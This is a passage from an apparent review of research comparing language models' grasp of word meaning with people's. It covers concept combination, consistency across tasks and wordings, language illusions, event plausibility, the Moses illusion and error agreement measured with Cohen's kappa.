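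Programs did no better at following instructions. In one study they describe, programs moving through simulated worlds learned what *not* meant with dozens of kinds of object, then had to follow instructions such as "find not the ball" with a new kind. They succeeded less than half the time in a flat grid and 60 to 80 percent of the time in a richer 3D world. Another program learned to walk to targets in every direction except southwest, and then never reached a target to its southwest. It often walked the right distance west or the right distance south, but not both.

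Lake and Murphy had no test for whether a model chooses words to serve goals, and only described the dialogue systems of the time. Booking systems had goals and information about flights and prices, but mostly replied with prepared text. Chatbots were more fluent but only reacted to what the user typed.

Lake and Murphy tested concept combination with phrases from an experiment that Murphy published in 1988. People know that empty stores lose money, though this is not typical of stores or of empty things. A property that belongs to the combination and not to its parts is called emergent. Murphy's participants rated the property as most typical of the combination for 15 of his 18 phrases, and Lake and Murphy gave those 15 to GPT-2. For example, they compared the probability that GPT-2 gave to "lose money" after "Empty stores" with its probability after "Crowded stores", "Stores", "Regular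 stores" and "Empty things". GPT-2 matched people if the probability was highest after "Empty stores".

GPT-2 matched people on 7 of the 15 phrases, where guessing would give about 3. It favored new saws over ancient ones for "are rusty", and clean bowls over dirty ones for "are sticky". Two of the matches, including "Green bicycles are painted green", may have come from repeating a word. Adding a sentence of context left the total at 7. People could not have failed this test, because Lake and Murphy kept only the phrases on which Murphy's participants had shown the effect. The test also assumes that a typical property is a probable continuation, but writers often leave out what everyone knows. That wouldn't explain, however, why GPT-2 favored clean bowls over dirty ones.

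For beliefs, Lake and Murphy had models complete sentences such as "A squirrel is a" and "Squirrels are" for 31 animals, with four categories to choose from. They also checked how often the two forms of the question produced different answers:

| | Correct, singular | Correct, plural | Answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.8% | 77.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-2 | 83.9% | 77.4% | 35.5% |

BERT answered that whales are mammals but that a whale is a fish. When asked in the singular whether each of 19 animals has legs, fins or wings, it chose wings every time, although none of them was a bird or a flying insect.

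These questions show whether a model's answers amount to a stable belief, but the requirement is about changing beliefs. On that point, Lake and Murphy relied on an argument. GPT-2 had written a story about "four-horned" unicorns, and they doubted that telling it that unicorns have one horn would help, because one more training sentence would have a trivial effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

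### Seeing, acting and talking to a partner

Leading models now take pictures as well as text, and the AI agents that Rmus and colleagues compared with people worked from screenshots and sent back commands. The objection that language models can't describe a scene or act on an instruction therefore no longer holds. Whether a model needs perception to *learn* meanings is a separate question about training. Acting on a web page is also much simpler than acting in a kitchen, so success there is not evidence that a model could pick up a knife carefully.

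Most of the errors that remain are visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture do not have steam rising from them. Models from several companies get it wrong, and it contains the word *not*, which the programs of 2020 failed to handle. But a model can also fail by overlooking the steam or miscounting the mugs, so the mistake is weak evidence that it misunderstands *not*.

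Conversation is harder to score, because the best description of an object depends on what the listener can see and has already heard. Psychologists study this with *tangrams*, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces, because they have no established names. Pairs of people who repeatedly discuss the same tangrams settle on short names for them. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) compared how well models and people who hadn't taken part in the conversations could follow such descriptions. Without the earlier conversation, models did far worse than these people, but with it they quickly reached an accuracy of about 0.8.

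Models are weaker as speakers. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models describing an object for a listener tend to include needless information and often fail to single the object out. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) cites Hua and Artzi, who found in 2024 that models, unlike people, don't spontaneously make their wording more efficient over several turns. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that words that depend on viewpoint, such as *this* and *that*, are harder than ordinary vocabulary for people and harder still for models that handle both images and text.

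These studies come closest to testing whether models choose words to serve a goal, which is the least settled of the five requirements. Researchers can measure whether a description helps the listener find the object. It is much harder to tell whether the model has a goal in Lake and Murphy's sense, a thought that exists before the words do, because researchers describe the goal to the model in words.

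### New combinations and new words

A simple way to combine two word vectors is to add them. In a well-known case, adding the vectors for *Vietnam* and *capital* gives a vector close to the one for *Hanoi*. Addition has trouble with phrases such as *ocean view* and *ocean wave* because it adds the same *ocean* vector to both, although the view is of the ocean and the wave is part of it. Comparing phrases for similarity can hide this weakness. Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger found in 2020 that models could use the similarity of individual words to predict which phrases people judge similar, and that the models did much worse without this clue. Emergent properties are a better test because the parts of a phrase don't have them.

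Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, built a much larger test than Murphy's, with 12,315 combinations of a phrase and a property. Some properties are emergent, as *unstable* is for an apple on a toothpick. Some come from a part, as *red* does for the same apple. Others are canceled, as *crisp* is for a rotten apple. Lake and Murphy had worried that models might already have met phrases like *sliced apples* in training. Song and colleagues therefore removed established phrases and measured how often the two words in each of the rest occur together in books, relative to chance:

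PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

The average was −1.03, so the words typically occurred together about half as often as chance would predict. For ordinary two-word concepts, the average was 5.78, so the words typically occurred together about 55 times as often as chance would predict.

Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then had to name a property that emerges from a phrase, or build a phrase that gives a noun a new property. For *apple* and *rare*, for example, "a blue apple" is a good answer, because neither apples nor blue things are rare. Another language model scored the answers by how much better the property fitted the whole phrase than its parts, and its scores agreed closely with those of human judges. GPT-4o scored 40.8 for naming properties and only 20.4 for building phrases. The requested property fitted its phrases fairly well, at 69.8, but it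 also fitted the parts, at 53.1, because GPT-4o had often chosen a part that already had the property.

People did better than the models on emergent properties and worse on canceled ones. But the human standard is shaky because only five students took part, one to three of them completed each test sheet, and Song and colleagues reported the best result. The models are also nearly two years old or older, so current models may not be as weak at building phrases.

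Song and colleagues also tried a method based on Collins and Loftus's spreading-activation theory of human memory. The model lists concepts related to each word, keeps the relevant ones, and repeats this before answering. With related concepts from a public database, GPT-4o's score for building phrases rose from 20.4 to 26.9. The gain shows that the steps help, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o takes them on its own, since the researchers had to impose them.

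Other studies used invented expressions, which no model can have seen. In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), linguists gave GPT-4o definitions of ten invented idioms, such as *to wink at Pringles*, and asked what they meant in new sentences. In one sentence, a teacher accused students of "trying to teleport Odysseus" because they planned to have AI summarize a novel. GPT-4o explained that the students had chosen an efficient shortcut that missed the point of reading the novel. It interpreted all ten idioms correctly, but the test was small, with only ten items and one model.

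*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a limit to this flexibility. People readily use the name of a container for its contents, as in "drink a glass", but less readily do the reverse. Models showed the same preference with made-up nouns, whose meaning they had to infer from context. English speakers also avoid "the asleep dog" and say "the dog that is asleep". Models followed this restriction with familiar adjectives but, unlike people, did not extend it to invented adjectives of the same kind. This may be because they didn't recognize the invented words as belonging with *asleep* and *afraid*.

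GPT-4o's success with the idioms also weakens the objection that models can't learn by being told. The unicorn argument concerned training, where one sentence does have little effect. But a model can also use a sentence in its current context without any training, as GPT-4o did with the definitions. This is learning only in a limited sense, because the model's weights stay the same and the definitions have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them. In people, such changes can last. According to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2022), adults keep adjusting what they know about a word in response to new uses throughout their lives. A model that only reads its context therefore meets the requirement to change beliefs on being told something, but only within a conversation.

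### One set of concepts, three tasks

Leading models can now do most of what Lake and Murphy listed, at least in part, so the list no longer separates models from people as it did in 2020. Consistency is a further test. If a person uses one representation of *cobra* in every task, different tasks should give much the same picture of what that person thinks a cobra is.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, applied this idea to 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles and amphibians. They used three methods:

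- **Features.** Over 1,000 Dutch speakers in Belgium listed features of various things, and four raters checked which features were true of which thing. Concepts that share features count as similar.
- **Triplets.** Eighteen American online workers each made 200 choices about which of two concepts was more similar to a third.
- **Ratings.** Ten American online workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

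Each method produces a map of the concepts. The researchers compared the maps much as Studdiford and colleagues did, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The human maps from features and triplets matched at 0.96, those from features and ratings at 0.84, and those from triplets and ratings at 0.72. The three human maps came from different people, and the feature map came from a different language.

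GPT-3 then did the same three tasks. Its feature and triplet maps matched at 0.72, which equals the worst match between human maps. Its ratings map accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the others. This is how GPT-3's maps compared with the human ones:

| GPT-3's map from | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
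| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3 appeared to organize concepts much as people do on the feature task but not on ratings, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which task they used. FLAN-XXL, an open model from Google, did even worse on ratings, where its map did not separate living from nonliving things.

Suresh and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that people draw on a stable conceptual core in every task, which language models may lack. Since GPT-3 adjusts its vectors to the context, the wording of a task can change the representation. Another explanation is that GPT-3's representations were fine but it was bad at turning them into numbers from 1 to 7. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that Collins and Quillian's critics couldn't tell whether the representation or the process was at fault. When models reasoned step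 by step before answering, their maps came closer to the human ones, but only some models became more coherent, and none were nearly as coherent as people.

The human result of 0.96 is also less impressive than it looks because, as with similarity ratings, broad categories can produce much of the match. Any sensible method will put snakes far from saws, and the human maps from triplets and ratings showed little structure within each category. Each human map also pools many people's answers, so the study doesn't show that any one person is as coherent as the group.

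GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer evidence is mixed. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that vectors from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 predicted human similarity ratings on SimLex-999, odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects, category membership, and ratings of objects on particular features. They did better than older word vectors that ignore context. These vectors look like the stable core that GPT-3 seemed to lack, since one set serves several tasks. But the researchers calculated the answers from the vectors, whereas Suresh and colleagues made the model do each task, so Llama 3 could still answer inconsistently when given the tasks. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as a fundamental difference between people and language models.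 That result holds for the models Suresh and colleagues tested, but finding out whether it holds for a current model would require giving that model the same three tasks.

### Answers that shift with the wording

Newer models answer more consistently than BERT did, but wording still affects their answers. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarizes studies of political and survey questions in which larger models were generally more robust. All models still changed some answers when researchers paraphrased a question or reversed the order of the options, and a few paraphrases changed a model's answer from agreement to disagreement.

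Averages can hide the effects of rewording. *Say It Another Way* (2025) rephrased questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, by switching between active and passive voice. Accuracy fell by 7.34 percent on questions about disability and rose by 3.1 percent on questions about sexual orientation. These changes would have partly canceled out in an average over all the questions.

A model can answer a repeated question consistently but change its answer when the question is reworded. BERT computes the same probabilities every time it is given the same sentence, yet it would call whales mammals and a whale a fish. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models that selected genes from experimental data. Each prompt gave very stable results over repeated runs, but two similar prompts gave different results. Those prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the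 change may have been a reasonable response to a different request. Few paraphrases mean exactly the same thing, so a changed answer is strong evidence of an unstable meaning only when the rewording should make no difference, as with *whale* and *whales*.

Kelly and colleagues combined both tests. They grouped their questions in fours that differed slightly in wording, objects or layout. When a model had to answer all the variants correctly on repeated tries, the average of the five best models fell to 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The exam probably overstates how often models fail simple questions in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries.

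People are inconsistent too, and a plausible model should be inconsistent to about the same degree. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey data. People gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85 percent of the time. A model called Scout did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight did so every time. Reversing the answer options on a question about attention to politics changed the share of people choosing a given answer by 4.4 percentage points. The change was half a point or less for three models and more than 10 points for a Mistral model. The benchmark apparently has links to a firm that sells simulated survey audiences, which gives it a commercial interest in such comparisons, but these results are unfavorable to the models.

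A single figure for consistency isn't enough. Scout repeated its answers about 93 percent of the time, more often than people did, but it also endorsed opposite descriptions of its personality about 21 percent of the time, again more often than people. Measuring only repetition would have made it look more reliable than a person.

People are also inconsistent on questions that have a correct answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 people on short problems, such as where Chicago lies relative to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. Participants had a second try at the problems they got wrong, and their two answers agreed only moderately. This probably understates how consistent people are, since some first answers will have been slips they would not repeat.

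Most of this evidence comes from opinions and reasoning problems, so it bears on word meaning only indirectly. People's sense of how closely they follow politics may be vague enough for the order of the options to change their answers, but their idea of a whale is clear enough that they wouldn't call one whale a fish and whales mammals. Inconsistency therefore counts most heavily against a model on questions that people answer almost the same way every time. Where people's answers do vary, a model whose answers never vary is also unlike them, unless the researcher wants to model only the stored meaning and treats the variation as noise in how people report it.

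## Whether models make the mistakes people make

BERT answered that a whale is a fish, a mistake many people have made. Hardly anybody would make the mistake of the program that took a car's open hood for a suitcase. Lake and Murphy suggested comparing mistakes as one of their two tests, and shared mistakes can reveal more about how a system works than shared correct answers do. For example, if two pupils multiply 17 by 24 and both write 408, they may have used different methods, since every sound method gives 408. If both write 388, they probably both forgot to carry the 2 when they multiplied 17 by 4.

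Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) make the same argument about people and machines in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of image recognition. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, because two systems that are only weakly equivalent make all the same errors but go through different steps.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two systems that are usually right will agree on most items even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 76 percent, the extra 8 points have to be judged against the 32 points that were available above chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

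κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Kappa is 1 when two systems get exactly the same items right and wrong, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the example, the person and the model share 8 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show that a kappa of 0.25 between two equally accurate systems is what would result if one copied a quarter of the other's answers and gave the rest independently. In their simulations, the 95 percent confidence interval around a kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. Many studies of language use a few dozen items, which would make the interval wider.

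This use of kappa is also limited because it counts only whether each answer was right. If a person calls a whale a fish and a model calls it a bird, both are wrong, so they count as agreeing. To compare error patterns fully, a researcher also needs to know which wrong answers the two gave.

Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare sixteen image-recognition networks with people on altered pictures. Errors were more consistent between networks than between people. But on line drawings, and on pictures that gave one object the texture of another, the networks' errors matched people's little more than chance predicts. Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to such comparisons. The gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between networks did not.

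### Wrong answers on a vocabulary test

Psychologists compared the wrong answers of people and language models long before anyone used kappa to do so. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, gave their model LSA 80 questions from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Each question asks which of four options is closest in meaning to a problem word. LSA picked the option whose vector had the highest cosine with the problem word's vector. For six questions, the encyclopedia LSA had learned from lacked the problem word, the right answer or both, so the researchers gave it a quarter of a point each, the expected score for a blind guess.

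LSA scored 64.4 percent, and applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 percent on the same questions. But LSA's score depended heavily on how far the researchers compressed its word vectors. After a correction for guessing, it got 52.5 percent with 300 numbers per word, 13 percent with two or three, and 16 percent with no compression. Landauer and Dumais used about 300 because that had worked well in other applications. Still, as with the rule for word associations, a good fit is weaker evidence when a setting can be adjusted to produce it.

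It is harder to make a model match people's wrong answers by adjusting one setting. Suppose the problem word is *physician* and the options are *doctor*, *nurse*, *chemist* and *sailor*. Students who miss the question will probably choose *nurse* more often than *sailor*, so a model with the same error pattern should give *nurse* a higher cosine with *physician* than it gives *sailor*. For the average question, the cosines of the three wrong options correlated at 0.44 with how often students chose them.

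LSA and the students favored some of the same wrong options, but the agreement was loose. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to about 19 percent of the variation, and each question's correlation is based on only three points, one for each wrong option. Any system that roughly captures the words' meanings would also be expected to show some agreement, because *nurse* is closer in meaning to *physician* than *sailor* is. Landauer and Dumais concluded that the model "closely mimicked" moderately proficient readers of English in judging similarity, though they did not take the match as proof that it worked in the same way.

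### Sentences that sound acceptable

A language illusion is a sentence that most people accept even though it is ill-formed or doesn't mean what they think it means. Readers often don't correct the mistake, as they do with some other misreadings. Illusions are a good test of whether models make human errors because a system that applied the rules of English strictly would reject them. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), GPT-2 and GPT-3 on three kinds of illusion.

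"More people have been to Russia than I have" is a comparative illusion. It sounds sensible, but *more people* must be compared with another number of people, and *I have* doesn't contain one. Readers may take it to mean that people have been to Russia more often than the speaker, or that others have been there and the speaker hasn't.

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" is a depth-charge illusion. It literally means that people can ignore any head injury, however trivial, but nearly everyone takes it as a warning never to ignore one. "No mountain is too high to be climbed" has the same construction, and it means that people can climb any mountain, however high.

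The third kind concerns words like *ever* and *any*, which usually need a negative word in the right place. "No hunter will ever shoot a bear" is fine, but "The hunter will ever shoot a bear" is not. The illusion arises in sentences like "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", where the *no* goes with *villager* and is in the wrong place to allow *ever*. People accept such sentences only when they have to judge quickly or read word by word.

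Zhang and colleagues used 32 sets of sentences for each illusion. Each set contained the illusion, a similar sentence that people accept and a similar one that people reject. A model counted as fooled if the illusion was clearly less unexpected for it than the sentence people reject. The researchers measured unexpectedness by the surprisal of a key word, such as *ever*, and by the perplexity of the whole sentence. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal of the words, so a sentence averaging 5 bits per word has a perplexity of 32.

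| Illusion | Fooled, by surprisal of a key word | Fooled, by perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | none | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Depth-charge | RoBERTa, GPT-3 | none |
| Misplaced *no* with *ever* | all four | none |

No model showed all three illusions on either measure. Zhang and colleagues tentatively concluded that models are more susceptible to illusions of sentence structure than to illusions of meaning, and that language models cannot serve as cognitive models of language processing. The results depended heavily on the measure, however. Every model shared the *ever* illusion with people when measured by surprisal, but none did when measured by perplexity.

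Even the agreement on *ever* is weaker evidence than it seems. In people, *no* produces the illusion, but *did not*, *didn't* and *never* in the same position do not. The models showed the illusion with these too. All four showed it with *never* when measured by surprisal, and with *didn't* when measured by perplexity. A model that accepts *ever* after almost any earlier negative word makes mistakes that people avoid, so its mistake with *no* probably has a different cause from theirs.

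A model can resist an illusion without understanding the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the depth-charge sentences with phrases such as *too trivial to not be ignored*, the models preferred the implausible sentences to the plausible ones. The models may have avoided the usual illusion because they could not interpret so many negatives at all.

*When Context Misleads* (2026), a newer study, found that models agreed more with people on a different illusion, which involves the word *again*. *Again* requires an earlier event of the same kind. In an invented example, a text says that Tom has never been to Paris, that his sister went last year, and that this summer Tom went to Paris again. The sister's trip can keep a reader from noticing that *again* makes no sense. The study used Dutch texts with misleading earlier passages, taken from three experiments on people, and found signs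 of the illusion in ten models that had learned Dutch. Both illusions can be described as a memory search that returns something similar to what is needed but wrong. In people, the illusion was clear in eye movements during reading but weaker in judgments of whether the text was acceptable, so the models' word probabilities match only part of the human behavior.

### Likely and unlikely events

Knowing what words mean includes knowing who usually does what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,215 pairs of sentences, most of which use the same words in a different order. The less plausible sentence may describe something impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", or only something unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People rated each sentence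 for plausibility from 1 to 7. Five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, were counted as right on a pair if they gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

| Kind of pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible (*teacher, laptop*) | 1.00 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Likely or unlikely (*nanny, boy*) | 0.95 | 0.74–0.84 |
| Typical or less typical (*the actor won the award* or *the battle*) | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
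| Likely or unlikely (*cop, criminal*), 38 pairs | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 |

People and models both found the pairs with two people harder than those with a person and an object, but the difference in score was 0.05 for people and between 0.13 and 0.22 for the models. The perfect human score on the pairs with a person and an object is partly due to the design, because Kauf and colleagues dropped participants who didn't rate the possible sentences at least a point higher than the impossible ones. The models' correlations with human ratings, which don't depend on a cutoff, show the same gap, averaging 0.59 for the pairs with a person and an object and 0.17 for the pairs with two people.

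Kauf and colleagues then found that fewer models chose correctly when people's ratings of the two sentences were closer together, so people and models tended to struggle with the same pairs. Of the 19 pairs that most of the models got wrong, four also had average human ratings that went against the answer key, as with "The orderly assisted the dentist". People and models share these errors because the question is doubtful, so the errors aren't evidence of a common strategy.

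The models also made errors that people did not. Only two of the five gave "The principal scolded the child" a higher probability than "The child scolded the principal", and only one gave a higher probability to the craftsman teaching the trainee than to the reverse. People had no doubt which event was more plausible in either pair.

Some of these failures may come from the comparison itself, though, because probability is an imperfect measure of plausibility, as it was in Lake and Murphy's test of phrases. A sentence's probability also depends on how many words it has and how common they are. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms (*The instructor purchased the computer*), people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.56. A model could represent that laptops don't buy teachers and still assign *instructor* a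 low probability.

In Kauf and colleagues' tests of possibility, the possible sentence was also the typical one, so a model could pass by recognizing what is typical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two. They also varied whether the key word was related to the rest of the sentence, as in these endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

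| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The hardest comparison is between a possible but unrelated ending and an impossible but related one, such as *guest* and *medication*. All 35 models scored at or below chance on it. They tended to give a parking ticket from a *brake* at least as high a probability as one from an *explorer*. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. All 35 were base models, trained only to predict text, so the result doesn't show how an assistant would answer if asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

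Related words also influence what people expect. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues in which people read about a visitor to an art museum waiting "in a long". Readers expected *painting* more strongly than *toothbrush* as the next word, though neither fits, and language models do the same. But in another experiment, people judged leaves a more sensible stuffing than water for a sweater used as a pillow, though both are odd choices. The models' mistake is therefore closer to what people expect from moment to moment than to what they conclude when they think about it.

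World knowledge also helps people choose between two readings of an ambiguous sentence. In Turkish, a clause like *who ran away from reporters* comes before the phrase it describes. In "the bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters", either the model or the bodyguard may have run, but the model has more reason to. For *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) wrote 40 such sentences, each with two possible readings, one more plausible than the other. In a timed test, 86 native speakers answered questions about who had done what, and plausibility strongly shifted their answers in the expected direction.

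Karakaş gave three language models the same sentences and compared the average log probability per token of two continuations, one for each reading. Plausibility had a weak or unstable effect on the models' preferences, or pushed them the wrong way. The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is too broad for a test of three models. One is a Turkish version of GPT-2, another has 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest has about 30 billion. People chose an answer while the models scored continuations, so the failure could lie partly in the scoring. The mismatch still matters for meaning, because no grammatical rule decides between the readings and readers have only world knowledge to rely on.

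### The Moses question

Many people answer "two" when asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ..." They know that Noah built the ark but don't notice the wrong name. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) suggests that it happens because people settle for a partial match between the words and what they remember. People are also less likely to notice a wrong word that is close in meaning to the right one. In a question about Snoopy, the dog in the *Peanuts* comics, they overlook *cat* more often than *mouse*. A model that shared this weakness should answer "two" and also overlook *cat* more often than *mouse*.

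*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that early and small language models, like many people, often answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on this question and on new ones like it, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. It also tested them on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Told that two cleaners need two hours to clean two rooms, GPT-3 answered that five cleaners need five hours to clean five rooms, when they need only two. The human-like mistakes appeared as models grew more capable, then disappeared in GPT-4.

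Newer models still accept false assumptions when a question presses them hard enough. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asked models about false claims at five levels, from a question that takes little for granted to one that strongly assumes the claim is true. These are the percentages of correct responses at the two extremes:

| Model | Weakest assumption | Strongest assumption |
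|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B, no reasoning | 74.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B, no reasoning | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 78.9 | 52.9 |

A model that rejects a claim when asked neutrally but accepts it when the question assumes it is much like a person who knows that Noah built the ark but still answers a question about Moses's ark. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. The resemblance may be superficial, because companies train assistants to be helpful, and such a model may accept a user's assumption for that reason rather than because it overlooked the error. The models in the table are also fairly small, and the results don't show how often people would accept the same claims. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions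 when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports a similar weakness and examines the wording of the question and the probability of the scenario as possible causes.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, borrow the term "semantic illusion" for a much larger class of model errors. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and settings. If the model ever answers correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion, because the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. If it is confidently wrong every time, they call the error a confabulation. For the typical semantic illusion, the two main models they tested answered only 17 and 13 percent of the paraphrases correctly.

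The test distinguishes a model that lacks the relevant knowledge from one that has it but fails to use it, and the Moses question depends on the same distinction in people. But one correct answer in many tries may be a lucky guess, especially if a question has few possible answers. The label "semantic illusion" also covers any confident error that rewording can fix, whether or not a person would make it. Showing that a model has semantic illusions in this sense therefore does not show that it has the same ones as people.

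### Fewer mistakes and less agreement

The closest recent match between human and model mistakes comes from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, which tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday problems. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants judge whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, and 79 percent of people chose it. When the problem was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 percent did. Changing the object shouldn't change the answer, but it affected models' responses too. The best-fitting model's scores on these paired problems correlated with people's at about 0.40.

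That model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. The correlation held after the researchers accounted for how common the word sequences were and how unlikely they were according to GPT-2. Some of the human "errors" may be sensible, since a person who reads about stew and a stove could reasonably assume that the writer mentions the stove because it heats the stew. The comparison would still be valid, because a model that makes the same errors still resembles people.

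The models that did best on these problems matched human answers less well because they avoided mistakes that people make. People got 71 percent right, Gemma 4 12B got 61 percent, GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 are no longer among the strongest models, so this mismatch has probably grown.

Part of this loss of agreement is arithmetic. Suppose a person gets 80 percent of the items right and a model gets 98 percent. Even if the person also missed every item that the model missed, they would agree on 82 percent of items, compared with 78.8 percent expected by chance, and kappa would be only 0.15. Kappa would be 0 if the model made no errors and the person made some, and undefined if neither made any. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the same point about image recognition, where agreement with people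 beyond chance necessarily falls toward zero as a model's accuracy nears 100 percent.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of answers the model would have copied from people, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but comparing a nearly perfect model with people is still uninformative. A model that errs on 2 percent of such items can have copied at most 4 percent of a person's answers, because half of the copied answers would be wrong.

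Researchers could instead make the model's task harder, for example by not letting it reason before it answers. That seems fair if the people also had to answer quickly. But a researcher who tries several restrictions and keeps the one that yields human-like errors has fitted the model to the data, much as researchers could fit the number of dimensions in LSA.

How much a missing error counts against a model also depends on whether the claim is about representation or processing. People who answer "two" to the Moses question know that Noah took the animals on the ark, so their mistake comes from how they use their knowledge. GPT-4's correct answer suggests that it checks the question differently from most people, but is little evidence that its representations of Moses and Noah differ from theirs. GPT-4 could therefore be a good model of human representations even if it is a poor model of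 how people process the question.

### Mistakes learned from people's writing

A language model learns from text by people who make mistakes, so it may make the same error only because the error appeared in its training text. This is a particular risk with famous test items such as the Moses question, which appears in articles and textbooks, sometimes with the wrong answer and sometimes with an explanation of the trick. A model might say "two" because writers often pair the question with that answer, and a later model might avoid the error because its training text included the explanation. A psychologist couldn't learn much from either result about how the model handles questions.

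New items make direct copying less likely, which is why the 2023 study that included the whale question used items written for it, but they don't rule out subtler copying. The puzzle about cleaners has the same form as an old one about machines making widgets, and in both the tempting answer is to repeat the number. A model could have learned from discussions of the old puzzle that this form goes with that kind of answer.

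The depth-charge sentence is a similar case. If writers use *too trivial to be ignored* when they mean that something deserves attention, a model that learns their usage will learn the illusion too. Few people would write that a hunter whom no villager trusted "will ever shoot a bear", so copying is less likely to explain the models' mistakes with *ever*.

Copying matters less when the error is a false belief, because people also pick up many of their false beliefs from what others say and write. If a model has absorbed the idea that whales are fish in this way, its stored meaning of *whale* resembles that of a person who believes it. The shared error is therefore some evidence about representation, though not evidence that the model and the person reason alike. Copying matters more for the Moses question, where the error of interest is failing to notice the wrong name. A model that copied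 the answer "two" has not made that error.

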